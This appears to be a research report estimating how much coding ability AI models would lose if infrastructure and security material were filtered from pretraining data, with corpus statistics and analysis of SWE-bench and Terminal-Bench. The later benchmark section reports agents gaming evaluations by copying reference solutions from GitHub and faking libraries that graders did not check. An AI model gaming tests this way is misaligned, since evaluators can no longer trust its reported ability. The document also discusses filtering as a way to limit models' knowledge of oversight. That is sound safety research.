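# The software-engineering cost of removing infrastructure and security content from AI training data

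## What would be removed, and what counts as a cost

Pretraining filtering means removing chosen material from the text and code on which developers first train an AI model. Some proposals would use it to keep models from learning about computer security, or about the systems that confine and monitor them. Much of this material is also part of everyday software engineering, such as setting file permissions, opening network ports, configuring servers and reading logs, so a model trained without it may be worse at programming. The engineering cost of the filter is this loss of ability on legitimate software work. No published experiment appears to have removed this material from a coding model's training data and then tested the model on long, practical programming tasks, so any estimate of the cost has to rely on related evidence.

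In this report, infrastructure content means code and text about packaging, deploying, configuring and monitoring software. Security content means code and text about protecting or attacking computer systems.

### How a coding model learns, and where a filter acts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build general-purpose AI models in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text and code. In pretraining, they feed this corpus to the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and train it to predict each next token. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that works through a task by running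 commands. In this stage, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, chosen datasets and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as code that passes its tests.

A pretraining filter acts on the corpus before pretraining starts. Document-level filtering removes whole documents. In the version Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog, a program scores every document for harmfulness, and the developers drop those above a threshold. Moving the threshold trades safety against usefulness. Token-level filtering acts on individual tokens within a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests two forms of it. In one, the model still receives the unwanted tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the tokens.

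Builders of code models already filter training data for a different purpose. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes curation that limits a model's exposure to vulnerable code so that it learns safer coding practices. That kind of filtering keeps material about security in the corpus.

Filtering the pretraining corpus also does not change post-training. Developers commonly train coding agents in live computing environments with a command line, where the agents would encounter some of the removed material unless developers filtered that stage too.

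### Why developers might want such a filter

The more familiar motive is preventing misuse. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that knowledge useful for defending a computer system is also useful for attacking it. Companies now limit dangerous help mostly by training models to refuse and by screening inputs and outputs. The models still have the ability to help, and a persistent user may find a way to get that help. A model that never saw the material has far less of this ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text.

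A second motive is to keep a model from learning how it is overseen. The forum essay *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that the less a model with bad aims knew about its overseers' methods, the harder it would find it to get past them. O'Brien and three co-authors have since pretrained models with and without text of this general kind, and found that those trained without it knew less about the subject but had similar general machine-learning knowledge. The essay targets research papers and forum discussion, which few programmers need. Extending the idea to sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted programs) and monitoring creates an engineering problem, because engineers build both out of ordinary containers, permissions and logs.

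### Three filter widths

A narrow filter removes only attack techniques. It would remove explanations of how a particular flaw lets an intruder in, but leave nearly everything else that programmers read. The forum post *on excluding dangerous information from training* sketches a similar filter, covering known vulnerabilities, methods of exploiting them, and intrusion tools such as Metasploit. But its list also includes two things that aren't attack techniques: memory protections that defend against exploits, and fuzzers, which feed odd inputs to software to find bugs and which many teams run as routine tests. It names Linux's networking code as a debatable case. So even with a narrow filter, the boundary between attack techniques and ordinary engineering material is unclear.

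The middle filter removes all security content, including the exploit write-up, the firewall tutorial and the forum answer about `chmod`, the command that sets who may read, change or run a file.

The broad filter also removes infrastructure content. This includes Dockerfiles, which contain the instructions the tool Docker uses to build a packaged application, and Kubernetes manifests, which describe how the Kubernetes system should run such packages on a group of machines. It also includes any logging call inside a web application, which may be a single line that writes a message to a record.

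The middle filter is the hardest of the three to define, because engineers write security settings into infrastructure files. Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container* directs them to do so. In a sample manifest from Microsoft (2023), the line `runAsNonRoot: true`, five lines above the port number, prevents Kubernetes from starting the application under the all-powerful "root" account. A document-level filter must either discard the whole manifest or keep the security line. A token-level filter could remove only that line, but a model trained on thousands of manifests without it would presumably omit it too. The model's services would start and answer requests, but more of them would run as root, and a test that checks only whether the service works would not detect this. The broad filter has the same problem with the logging call, because removing the file that contains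 it also removes a web application.

Suppose, for example, a programmer has written a small web service and wants to package it, run it as a non-root user, open a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) and read its logs. Docker's *Python language-specific guide* covers the packaging and the port for such a service, and its *Containerize a Python application* includes an explicit line for the non-root user.

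| Step | Typical material | Narrow filter | Middle filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package the service | Dockerfile, build command | Untouched | Untouched, unless whole files go | Removed |
| Run it as a non-root user | `USER appuser`, file permissions | Untouched | Removed | Removed |
| Open a port | `EXPOSE 8000`, port mapping, firewall rule | Untouched | Firewall rule removed | Removed |
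| Read its logs | Log commands, logging calls | Untouched | Untouched | Removed |

The narrow filter affects none of the four steps, the middle filter affects one and part of another, and the broad filter affects all four. The broad filter leaves only the service itself, which in Docker's sample is five lines of code, excluding comments. The accompanying Dockerfile has more than twice that many instructions. A toy project exaggerates the proportion of configuration. In a real product, the application code is usually much longer than the configuration, but the product still does not run without it.

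Good defaults can reduce the loss. The base image in the *Python language-specific guide* already runs as a non-root user, so a programmer who follows the guide doesn't have to write the line that sets one.

### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious cost is *lost facts*. A model may no longer know the syntax of a port mapping or the meaning of a permission code. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering suits this kind of knowledge because precise facts come from a small subset of documents, whereas broad tendencies such as toxicity do not. If that is right, the exact wording of a Kubernetes manifest should disappear about as readily as a fact of virology. But missing facts are also easy to supply from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it was provided in context, for instance by a search tool. A coding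 agent with access to the manuals is in much the same position.

*Lost skill on nearby tasks* is harder to repair with a manual. Researchers call the subject they want to remove the forget domain and the subjects they want to keep the retain domain. Entanglement is the degree to which removing the first lowers performance on the second. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, token-level filtering slightly lowered scores in neighbouring biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. Entanglement may be higher in security, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from a method applied after pretraining. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) needed an extra set of harmless security questions to keep its models from refusing too much, because benign security knowledge lies close to the hazardous kind. In biology, general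 text had been enough. Some experiments express such losses as a compute ratio, the fraction of a baseline model's training compute at which it matched the filtered model on the domain.

*Lost training tokens* would hurt the model whatever their subject, because it would have less to learn from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of about 670 million tokens from a public web crawl with five filtered versions of it. Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered one. However, those filters select for quality, and even the gentlest discarded about half the data. They also do the most harm when text is scarce and the model has to train on the same pages many times. Removing a small subject from an ample corpus should do little harm through lost tokens, and developers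 can replace what they remove with other text.

An experiment can separate the effect of losing tokens from the effect of losing material that teaches a particular skill by also testing the removal of an equal amount of random material. Marosi and Antal (2026) ran this control on chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. When they withheld 90% of the training signal for replies to check, the model learned the skill late, but withholding the same amount of signal at random caused no delay.

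*Good documents removed by classifier error* make up the remaining cost. Rathi and Radford observe that whether the word "virus" belongs to medicine or to computing depends on its context, and engineering has many such words. Programmers `kill` a process to stop it, and "dependency injection" is a harmless way of organising code. Rathi and Radford's best document classifier for medicine scored 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines how much of the target a classifier catches with how much of what it catches is correct (1 is perfect). Their best token classifier scored 0.89. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target but also more harmless text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers may discover that curation was ineffective only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to train again from scratch.

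### Two expectations about the size of the cost

People who expect a small cost point to how little text would be removed. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that the text to be removed is a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and predicts large safety gains with almost no loss of general ability. *on excluding dangerous information from training* makes a similar case for removing offensive security content, which it regards as narrow and self-contained. Neither paper reports an experiment or proposes removing Dockerfiles.

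Optimists can add that a model may relearn whatever it turns out to need. Marosi and Antal tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with documents about the programming language Rust cut to 3% of their usual share. On 212 small Rust tasks, 18% of its attempts compiled (were accepted as valid programs), against 45% for an unfiltered model. The researchers then continued training on the full corpus for a stretch equal to 13% of the model's training tokens, after which the figures were 37% and 41%.

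The same experiment counts against the argument from proportions. Rust made up only about 0.22% of the training text, yet removing it cut the model's success on Rust tasks by more than half. Removing a small share of the text loses few training tokens, but the size of that share is a poor guide to how the model will do on work that depends on the missing subject.

Easy relearning also weakens the case for filtering, since an attacker with a copy of the model can retrain it too. The resistance to retraining that O'Brien and colleagues reported is compatible with this, because their attack used only 300 million tokens. Marosi and Antal put that at 0.055% of the pretraining total, far less than the amount needed to restore Rust ability.

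The opposite expectation rests on how often engineering work depends on this material. A programmer who writes only application code may still need a container to run it, permission to save a file and a log to find out why it crashed. An agent has to complete all of these steps, and small losses in reliability compound. If a task has 20 steps and the agent completes each with probability 0.99, it finishes the task about 82% of the time. At 0.95 per step, it finishes about 36% of the time. This illustration is pessimistic because it treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts. Real agents notice failures and try again, but to do so they have to understand error messages and logs, and the broad filter removes much of the text from which a model would learn to read them.

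## How much public code and text concerns infrastructure and security

No public training corpus has labels for infrastructure or security content, so an estimate of what each filter would remove has to combine file types, file names and the output of text classifiers. By volume, files devoted to infrastructure make up roughly 0.5% to 1% of public code, and security text makes up between 0.5% and 0.8% of a large web crawl. The figures for infrastructure are much larger when counting projects or programmers. About a quarter of popular GitHub projects contain a Dockerfile, and about 70% of respondents to a 2025 survey of programmers used Docker.

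### File types in The Stack

The Stack is a series of open datasets for training code models, drawn from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which held 3,136 GB of code in 30 languages under licences that put few conditions on reuse. Three of these languages are used mostly for infrastructure: Dockerfiles (1.95 GB), shell scripts, which are lists of commands for the command line (8.69 GB), and PowerShell, Microsoft's equivalent (3.37 GB). Together they come to 14.01 GB, or 0.45% of the dataset.

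Infrastructure files make up 5.45 million of the dataset's 317.4 million files, or 1.7%. That is almost four times their share of bytes, because they are short. The average Dockerfile in the dataset is about 1.5 kilobytes, while the average file is nearly 10. Bytes are the better measure of how much training text a model would lose, but file counts better show how many separate examples it would lose, since even a short Dockerfile is a complete example of how to package an application.

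In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) built the next version from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, and trained the StarCoder2 models on it. The same three file types took up about twice the share of bytes that they did in the previous version.

| File type | Version 1, share of bytes | Version 1, share of files | Version 2 training set, share of bytes | Version 2 training set, share of files |
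|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerfile | 0.06% | 0.40% | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| Shell | 0.28% | 1.15% | 0.70% | 1.89% |
| PowerShell | 0.11% | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.45% | 1.72% | 0.89% | 2.37% |

Most of that increase came from changes to the rest of the corpus. Before quality filtering, shell scripts were 0.31% of version 2. The filters then cut HTML from 2,420 GB to 99 GB and JavaScript from 1,115 GB to 200 GB, while shell scripts lost about a third of their volume. Filtering by licence has a similar effect. By volume, about half the Dockerfiles that Kocetkov and colleagues collected had a permissive licence, compared with about a tenth of all code. In their larger collection, which was not filtered by licence, Dockerfiles were 0.013% of the bytes. Each percentage therefore describes one corpus, and a developer who selected data differently could easily get half or double the figure.

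Many of these files are also near-copies of each other. Removing near-duplicates from version 1 cut the volume of Dockerfiles by 72%, compared with 54% for the dataset as a whole. This slightly strengthens the case for filtering, since a model might relearn such a repetitive format from a modest number of examples.

The current version, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), is much larger. It covers 224 million repositories (a repository is one project's folder of files) as they stood in August 2025. According to Hugging Face, the cleaned training set contains 15.9 TB of code from 173 million repositories, or about 4.9 trillion tokens. Sizes for YAML, Terraform and other individual languages are not on the dataset's card but in a separate statistics file. If Dockerfiles still account for 0.06% of the bytes, as they did in both earlier versions, the training set contains about 3 billion tokens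 of them. At version 2's combined share of 0.89%, the three file types would amount to about 44 billion tokens.

### What file types miss

The largest gap in this count is YAML, a plain-text format for settings and data. Programmers use it for Kubernetes manifests and build pipelines, but also for translations, test data and the front matter of blog posts, so a file ending in `.yml` may or may not concern infrastructure.

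*StarCoder* (2023), the paper on a code model trained on the first Stack, shows how much the share of infrastructure code depends on the treatment of YAML. The dataset had 28.36 GB of YAML after near-duplicates were removed. The developers discarded files that looked like data, which left 3.76 GB, and then gave YAML the weight of only 1 GB in training so that the model would learn the format without memorising the contents. YAML, Dockerfiles, shell and PowerShell together made up 0.73% of the final mixture. The share would have been about 1.1% with all 3.76 GB of filtered YAML, and about 4% with the full 28.36 GB. The 4% figure is far too high as an estimate of infrastructure content, since most of the discarded volume was data.

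StarCoder's developers also left out configuration languages such as Nix and Puppet. Their list of 86 languages does not include HCL, the language of Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and networks from written instructions. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* (2025) places HCL among the site's top ten languages. At least one well-known code model has therefore already been trained on data with some infrastructure content left out, to improve data quality and limit the computation needed. StarCoder does not show what the missing files would have contributed, because the omission was only partial and its developers made many other changes at the same time.

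Ordinary source files are harder to classify than YAML. A Python program may call `os.chmod` to change a file's permissions, `logging` to record an error and `socket` to open a network connection, but a count by file type lists it only as Python, which alone made up 7.9% of StarCoder's mixture. The broad filter covers all three calls and the middle filter covers the permissions call, so a file-type count understates what either filter would remove.

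Some infrastructure content is also outside code files. Documentation in Markdown, the format of most project instructions, was 9.8% of StarCoder's training mixture, and discussions of bugs and feature requests on GitHub were another 7.1%. Both often explain how to install a program, run it in a container or interpret its error messages. StarCoder's developers had already removed automated comments from the discussions, partly because these tended to be long and full of logs.

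### A better count from paths and imports

File paths would settle many of the doubtful cases. The card for the second version, BigCode's *the-stack-v2*, includes each file's path among the data fields, and version 3 keeps the paths too. A script could select files named `Dockerfile`, YAML files in `.github/workflows`, and YAML files that open with `apiVersion` and `kind`, two fields that every Kubernetes manifest needs.

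Researchers already use folders and file names to identify infrastructure files. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) used the workflow folder to find 27,863 pipeline files in 7,668 Java, Python and C++ projects, or about 3.6 per project. In *Revisiting Dockerfiles in Open Source Software Over Time*, Eng and Hindle (2021) searched for file names containing "Dockerfile" and ran each result through a parser. Of about 10.07 million candidates, 4.3% were not valid Dockerfiles. The name is evidently a reliable sign that a file is a Dockerfile, although this check cannot detect Dockerfiles with other names.

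Ordinary source code can be measured in a similar way, using import statements. Most programs declare near the top which libraries they use, so a script could count Python files that import `logging`, `socket` or `cryptography`, and their equivalents in other languages. It should report both the total size of the matching files, which a document-level filter would remove, and the total size of the lines that use the libraries, which is closer to what an ideal token-level filter would remove. For a 500-line web application with three logging calls, the two totals differ by a factor of more than 100.

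Neither method catches everything. Some languages need no import to write a log message, and a program can contain a security check without using a security library. In the full version 3 corpus, 14.8 billion of the 43.9 billion file entries are text files whose language the software could not identify. The dataset records their paths but not their contents. Some are presumably configuration files and logs.

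### Share of projects against share of bytes

Infrastructure's measured share of public code can depend heavily on whether one counts files or repositories. Eng and Hindle studied World of Code, a research collection that held 9.2 billion distinct files from 135 million distinct repositories in 2020. Its 9.6 million valid Dockerfiles made up only 0.10% of the files but came from 1.95 million repositories, or 1.4% of the total. A single library of images for small connected devices supplied nearly a tenth of all the Dockerfiles.

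The share is much higher among actively maintained projects. Hora, Montandon and Costa (2026), in *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, randomly sampled 10,000 repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), at least 100 recorded changes and some activity in 2026. Of these, 23.9% contained a Dockerfile, 46.8% a shell script and 77.3% a `workflows` folder, where GitHub's automation service keeps its instructions for building and testing code. Among the sampled projects that already existed in 2016, 5.7% had a Dockerfile that year, 38.0% a shell script and 0.2% a `workflows` folder.

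Most repositories are very different from those in this sample. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) drew repositories from GitHub at random and found 626,637 that were public and not archived. Only 20,001 of them, or 3.2%, had run GitHub's automation service during 2024. A run is a stricter test than the presence of a folder, but this cannot explain much of the gap between 3% and 77%. The typical public repository is small and soon abandoned. The few samples that Hugging Face displays from version 3 include a calculator and a practice navigation bar.

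Maintained projects matter more for the engineering cost because they resemble the software that companies pay programmers and coding agents to work on. A broad filter that discarded whole files would remove very little text from these projects but leave most of them incomplete. The Stack v3 groups its training data by repository so that models can learn how the parts of a project fit together. After filtering, a model would train on thousands of well-maintained projects that still had their source code and tests but lacked the files used to build, test and deploy them.

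### Programmers and their questions

Surveys of programmers give even higher figures. In the 2024 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 54% of all respondents and 59% of professional developers used Docker's software, according to Docker's *2024 Stack Overflow Developer Survey* (2024). AWSInsider's *Big dev survey AWS edged out by Docker and npm* (2025) reports a 17-point rise in the next edition, which implies about 71% in 2025, though part of the rise came from a change in how the survey grouped technologies. Stack Overflow published a newer edition in October 2026, but the summary in ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) contains no figure for Docker.

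Developers can use a tool without needing to know it well. CNCF (2026), the industry foundation that hosts Kubernetes, estimates that 39% of developers worldwide now work with "cloud native" technologies such as containers, and reports that many of them use Kubernetes only through an internal platform that a separate team maintains. A coding model at a company with such a platform might never have to write a Kubernetes manifest, but it would still have to work out why the platform had rejected its program.

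Programmers' questions would be a useful third measure, because they show where people get stuck. Counting the Stack Overflow questions tagged `docker`, `kubernetes`, `permissions`, `logging` or `firewall`, with each question counted once, would give a minimum for that site, since somebody whose Python script fails for lack of a file permission may tag the question only `python`. Some of Stack Overflow's sister sites would need no tag count. The broad filter would remove nearly all of Server Fault, which is for system administrators, and of the DevOps site, as well as much of Unix & Linux. The middle filter would be enough to remove Information Security. Web crawls also collect pages from sites like these, so an estimate for the whole web covers part of this material.

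### Security text on the web

The best measure of security text comes from *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), a project to build a language model for security work. To find training data, *RedSage* trained a classifier to recognise pages about cybersecurity and ran it on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2013 to 2024. The classifier learned from posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange and papers from a research archive, with labels taken from forum categories, tags and keywords. It flagged about 125 million documents, containing 89.8 billion tokens.

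These 89.8 billion tokens are 0.60% of FineWeb if the collection has about 15 trillion tokens (89.8 / 15,000), or 0.52% if it has 17.2 trillion. The paper gives both sizes, and it also states a share of 0.77% without showing the calculation. The share rose steadily from older crawls to newer ones, so a corpus of recent pages would probably contain a larger share.

The classifier's errors could change the estimate more than these discrepancies do. On a validation set of about 2,460 texts, 93.8% of the texts it flagged were about security (its precision), and it flagged 90.2% of the security texts (its recall). Together with its overall accuracy of 97.3%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the unrelated texts. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of FineWeb, because it flagged only 0.51% of the documents in total. But if it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of FineWeb's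 roughly 24.5 billion documents, that would be about 24 million pages, a fifth of everything it flagged.

The choice of threshold matters so much because the target is only half a percent of the corpus, so nearly every document is a possible false alarm. If a developer lowers the threshold to catch the last tenth of the security pages, and this also flags another 0.5% of ordinary pages, the amount of text removed roughly doubles. Almost all of the extra text would be harmless, and much of it would probably come from related subjects such as networking and system administration, which use the same vocabulary.

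Other security collections are far smaller. Suryanto and colleagues list 2.57 billion tokens of pretraining text for Primus, from the security company Trend Micro, and 5.1 billion for Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B. These would be 0.02% and 0.03% of 15 trillion tokens. The collections are poor guides to how much security text exists, because their makers were choosing good teaching material and did not need most of the rest. RedSage's own training set also shrank, to 11.7 billion tokens, after the researchers mixed in some general text, removed near-duplicates and cut the remainder to fit their computing budget.

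RedSage also shows how much the material that specialists collect as security knowledge overlaps with what any system administrator reads. Besides the web pages, the researchers assembled about 150 million tokens of trusted security material by hand. More than half of it, 78.9 million tokens, consists of manual pages for Unix commands and short summaries of how to use command-line tools. About three-quarters of a supplementary collection of 700 million tokens comes from general computer-education sites and from the documents that define internet protocols. A middle filter trained on this selection would remove the manual for `chmod`, and probably the manual for `ls`, which only lists files.

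### Estimates for the three filters

Only the estimate of the middle filter's effect on web text is based on a direct measurement. The upper estimate of 0.8% is RedSage's 0.77%, rounded. The lower estimate of about 0.4% is the 0.52% figure reduced by a fifth to account for false alarms.

RedSage's hand-picked material gives a rough guide for the narrow filter. Offensive techniques account for 37.8 million tokens, which is 25% of the smaller collection and 4.4% of the two collections combined. Applying these proportions to the middle filter's estimates gives 0.02% to 0.2% of web text. This assumes that the researchers' selection resembles the web, which is doubtful because they deliberately sought out hacking tutorials. No file type corresponds to attack code, so the estimate for code uses the web figure.

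No one has measured infrastructure text on the web with a comparable classifier. The broad filter's range is based on the assumption that the web has half to twice as much infrastructure text as security text, which gives a total of 0.6% to 2.3%.

The low estimates for code are for a filter that removes only dedicated files and passages. For the broad filter, the low estimate adds StarCoder's 0.73% for infrastructure file types to 0.4% for security content, a share taken from web text. The high estimates are for a filter that discards every source file with a match. They use guesses that files with security-related imports hold 3% of the bytes and that files importing any logging, networking or security library hold 10%. Adding 4% for dedicated files and unfiltered YAML to the 10% gives about 14% for the broad filter. The import count described above could replace both guesses within days.

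The last column combines the others for a corpus with one part code to three parts web text. This mixture is illustrative because developers of leading models rarely publish theirs. Even the column's lowest figure for the broad filter, 0.7%, is about three times Rust's share of the text in Marosi and Antal's experiment, where removing most of the Rust text did clear harm.

| Filter | Code, low to high | Web text, low to high | Mixed corpus, low to high |
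|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: attack techniques | 0.02% to 0.2% | 0.02% to 0.2% | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Middle: all security content | 0.4% to 3% | 0.4% to 0.8% | 0.4% to 1.3% |
| Broad: security and infrastructure content | 1.1% to 14% | 0.6% to 2.3% | 0.7% to 5% |

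## What SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench require a model to know

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two widely used families of tests for coding agents, differ sharply in how often their tasks need the infrastructure and security content that a filter would remove. Most SWE-bench tasks need almost none of it, because the agent repairs a program that is already installed. Terminal-Bench includes system administration and security tasks, so its scores should fall further if a model lacks this content. Neither covers much of the work of deploying a service and keeping it running.

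SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps in a real computing environment and is scored on the result. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the environment and returns the outputs.

### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench (2023) is built from issues, meaning bug reports and feature requests, that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task gives the model the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The model has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. A test harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and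 after a correct fix, so it detects damage to other features. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

The model usually works in a container that already holds the project and the libraries it needs. It can search and edit files and run programs until it finishes or runs out of time.

Later versions keep this format. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026). SWE-Bench Pro is meant to be harder. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The solutions often span several files, and each task includes written requirements.

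In one public SWE-bench Verified task, `django__django-11099`, the website framework Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Django checked usernames against a regular expression, a pattern that the text has to match, and the pattern ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break. The human fix changed two places in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. An agent could find the file by searching for the name in the issue, make the two edits and run the existing tests.

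The task requires no knowledge of containers, ports or logs. It is somewhat related to security, since the bug is in code that checks user input and the file is in Django's authentication folder, so a middle filter might remove that file from the training data. But the fix depends on a detail of regular expressions that ordinary programming text also covers.

### How much infrastructure and security SWE-bench contains

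The people who build a SWE-bench task do most of its infrastructure work in advance. They choose a base image, install the right versions of the libraries and confirm that the tests run. This is enough work that SWE-bench-Live, a version that keeps adding new issues, uses a separate agent, RepoLaunch, to do it. *EnvPilot* (2026) compares agents that set up software, and had to adapt a well-known SWE-bench agent from repairing code to installing dependencies before including it.

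The scoring also gives an agent no direct credit for most infrastructure work, such as configuring its machine. In the revised version by Dan and colleagues, the harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies them to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there, so packages the agent installed and servers it started do not carry over. The researchers chose this arrangement to prevent cheating.

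Agents still need to build programs, run tests and understand the errors. The same researchers measured how three models spent their time. GLM-5.3 spent 30% to 58% of it testing, building and checking code, depending on the harness. For all three models, running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task, after controlling for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. Because the broad filter removes much of the text that teaches these skills, it could lower SWE-bench scores even though few of the tasks are about infrastructure.

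The subject matter also varies between versions. Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and SymPy, an algebra library, supplies another 75. SWE-Bench Pro has more projects that are themselves infrastructure or security tools, including Ansible, which configures groups of servers; Teleport, which controls access to servers; and Vuls, which scans machines for known vulnerabilities. Dan and colleagues selected a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, largely because several families of models had failed them, and 18 of the 51 come from these three projects.

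A task may need less specialist knowledge than the project's subject suggests. One task from Vuls, a security tool, involves ordinary text handling. The program has to list the applications on a Mac, and when it can't read an application's name, it should use the folder's name without the ending `.app`. A task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, is closer to infrastructure work. The agent has to replace an old setting for Jaeger, a tool that traces requests through a system, with a more general tracing setting, but it can read the existing settings and copy their form.

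SWE-Bench Pro should therefore be more sensitive than SWE-bench Verified to a middle or broad filter, but probably not by much. Researchers could check this by labelling each task by what its reference patch requires rather than by the project it comes from.

### High scores and leaked solutions

Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves about 20 tasks unsolved. A model this strong could lose some ability and still solve nearly all the tasks it solves now, perhaps by taking more steps. An unchanged score after filtering would therefore be weak evidence that the filter had not reduced its software-engineering ability.

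Many of the solutions have also leaked into training data. OpenAI got all three models it tested, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reproduce details of particular tasks or fixes. Given only the identifier of the Django username task above, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new regular expression and the line numbers of the change.

The same investigation found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% (about 82) of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. OpenAI judged the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written, even for a capable model. But if Opus 5 fails only about 20 tasks in total, it must pass at least 62 of the flawed ones. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about what the hidden tests check, but memory of the original fixes is a likely explanation for others.

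Leaked solutions can make filtering look less harmful or more harmful than it is. Removing Dockerfiles would leave a leaked Django patch in the training data, so the model could still pass a task from memory even if its general skill had declined. But a middle filter might remove Django's authentication files and the discussions of their bugs. The score would then fall partly because the model had lost a leaked answer, which would not affect its usefulness for new work.

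OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Dan and colleagues then repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. They also found agents looking up the answers. One frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when the researchers blocked GitHub. Other agents, unable to download a library, built a fake version of it where the original grading method did not check.

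Faking a library requires some knowledge of how software packages work, so on a benchmark that allows such tricks, a filtered model might score lower partly because it is worse at cheating. The revised version removes much of this problem by blocking nearly all network access and grading in a clean container. But Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in this version, so the benchmark can barely distinguish between the best models. It is more useful for weaker models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which solves 87.2% of the full set and 52.9% of the Hard subset.

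### How Terminal-Bench works

Terminal-Bench tasks are done at a command line and do not have to end in a patch. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four main parts of a task in version 2.0: written instructions, a Docker container to work in, tests that check the result, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. With the benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, the model sends keystrokes to a terminal and reads the screen. The score is the share of tasks whose tests pass.

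Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories. In the task files, 26 are labeled software engineering, 9 system administration and 8 security. The other 46 fall into 13 categories such as scientific computing, data science and debugging. By these labels, the system administration and security tasks, which directly involve material that a broad filter would remove, make up about a fifth of the benchmark.

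The system administration task `nginx-request-logging` resembles the small web service described earlier. The agent has to install Nginx, a common web server, make it listen on port 8080, log each request in a given format, and limit how quickly one visitor can send requests. It would typically install the package, edit the configuration file, check it for mistakes with Nginx, start the server and send a test request. Nearly every step uses knowledge that the broad filter removes. The middle filter would mainly affect the limit on requests, because programmers use such limits to protect servers from abuse.

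In the security task `openssl-selfsigned-cert`, the agent creates a private key and a certificate, the two files a server needs for encrypted connections. It must also set the key's permissions so that only the owner can read or change it. This is routine defensive work, and a middle filter would remove text about it, though a narrow filter should not. In another security task, `crack-7z-hash`, the agent must recover the password of an encrypted archive. Password cracking is an attack technique, so even a narrow filter could lower performance on this task.

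The labels probably understate how much infrastructure knowledge the benchmark requires. A task in data science or model training can involve installing libraries, fixing file permissions or finding out why a process stopped. Because every task has a reference solution, a researcher could search all 89 solutions for commands such as `chmod`, edits to server settings and open ports. That would show how many tasks use such knowledge, although an agent might solve a task without it.

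Alibaba's Terminal-Bench Pro is a larger benchmark in the same style, with 400 tasks divided evenly among eight categories. Two of the categories are system administration and security, which implies about 50 tasks each. It is therefore better suited to comparing a filter's effect on these two categories with its effect on games or data processing.

### Manuals, time limits and harnesses

Terminal-Bench agents can use the internet, so a filtered model could look up the format of an Nginx log. The leaderboard scores any attempt that finds the task's solution online as zero, but it allows the use of ordinary documentation. The benchmark therefore measures the skills a model loses through filtering better than the facts it loses. Its results are realistic for a company whose agents have web access, but they would underestimate how much filtering hurts a company that runs its agents offline.

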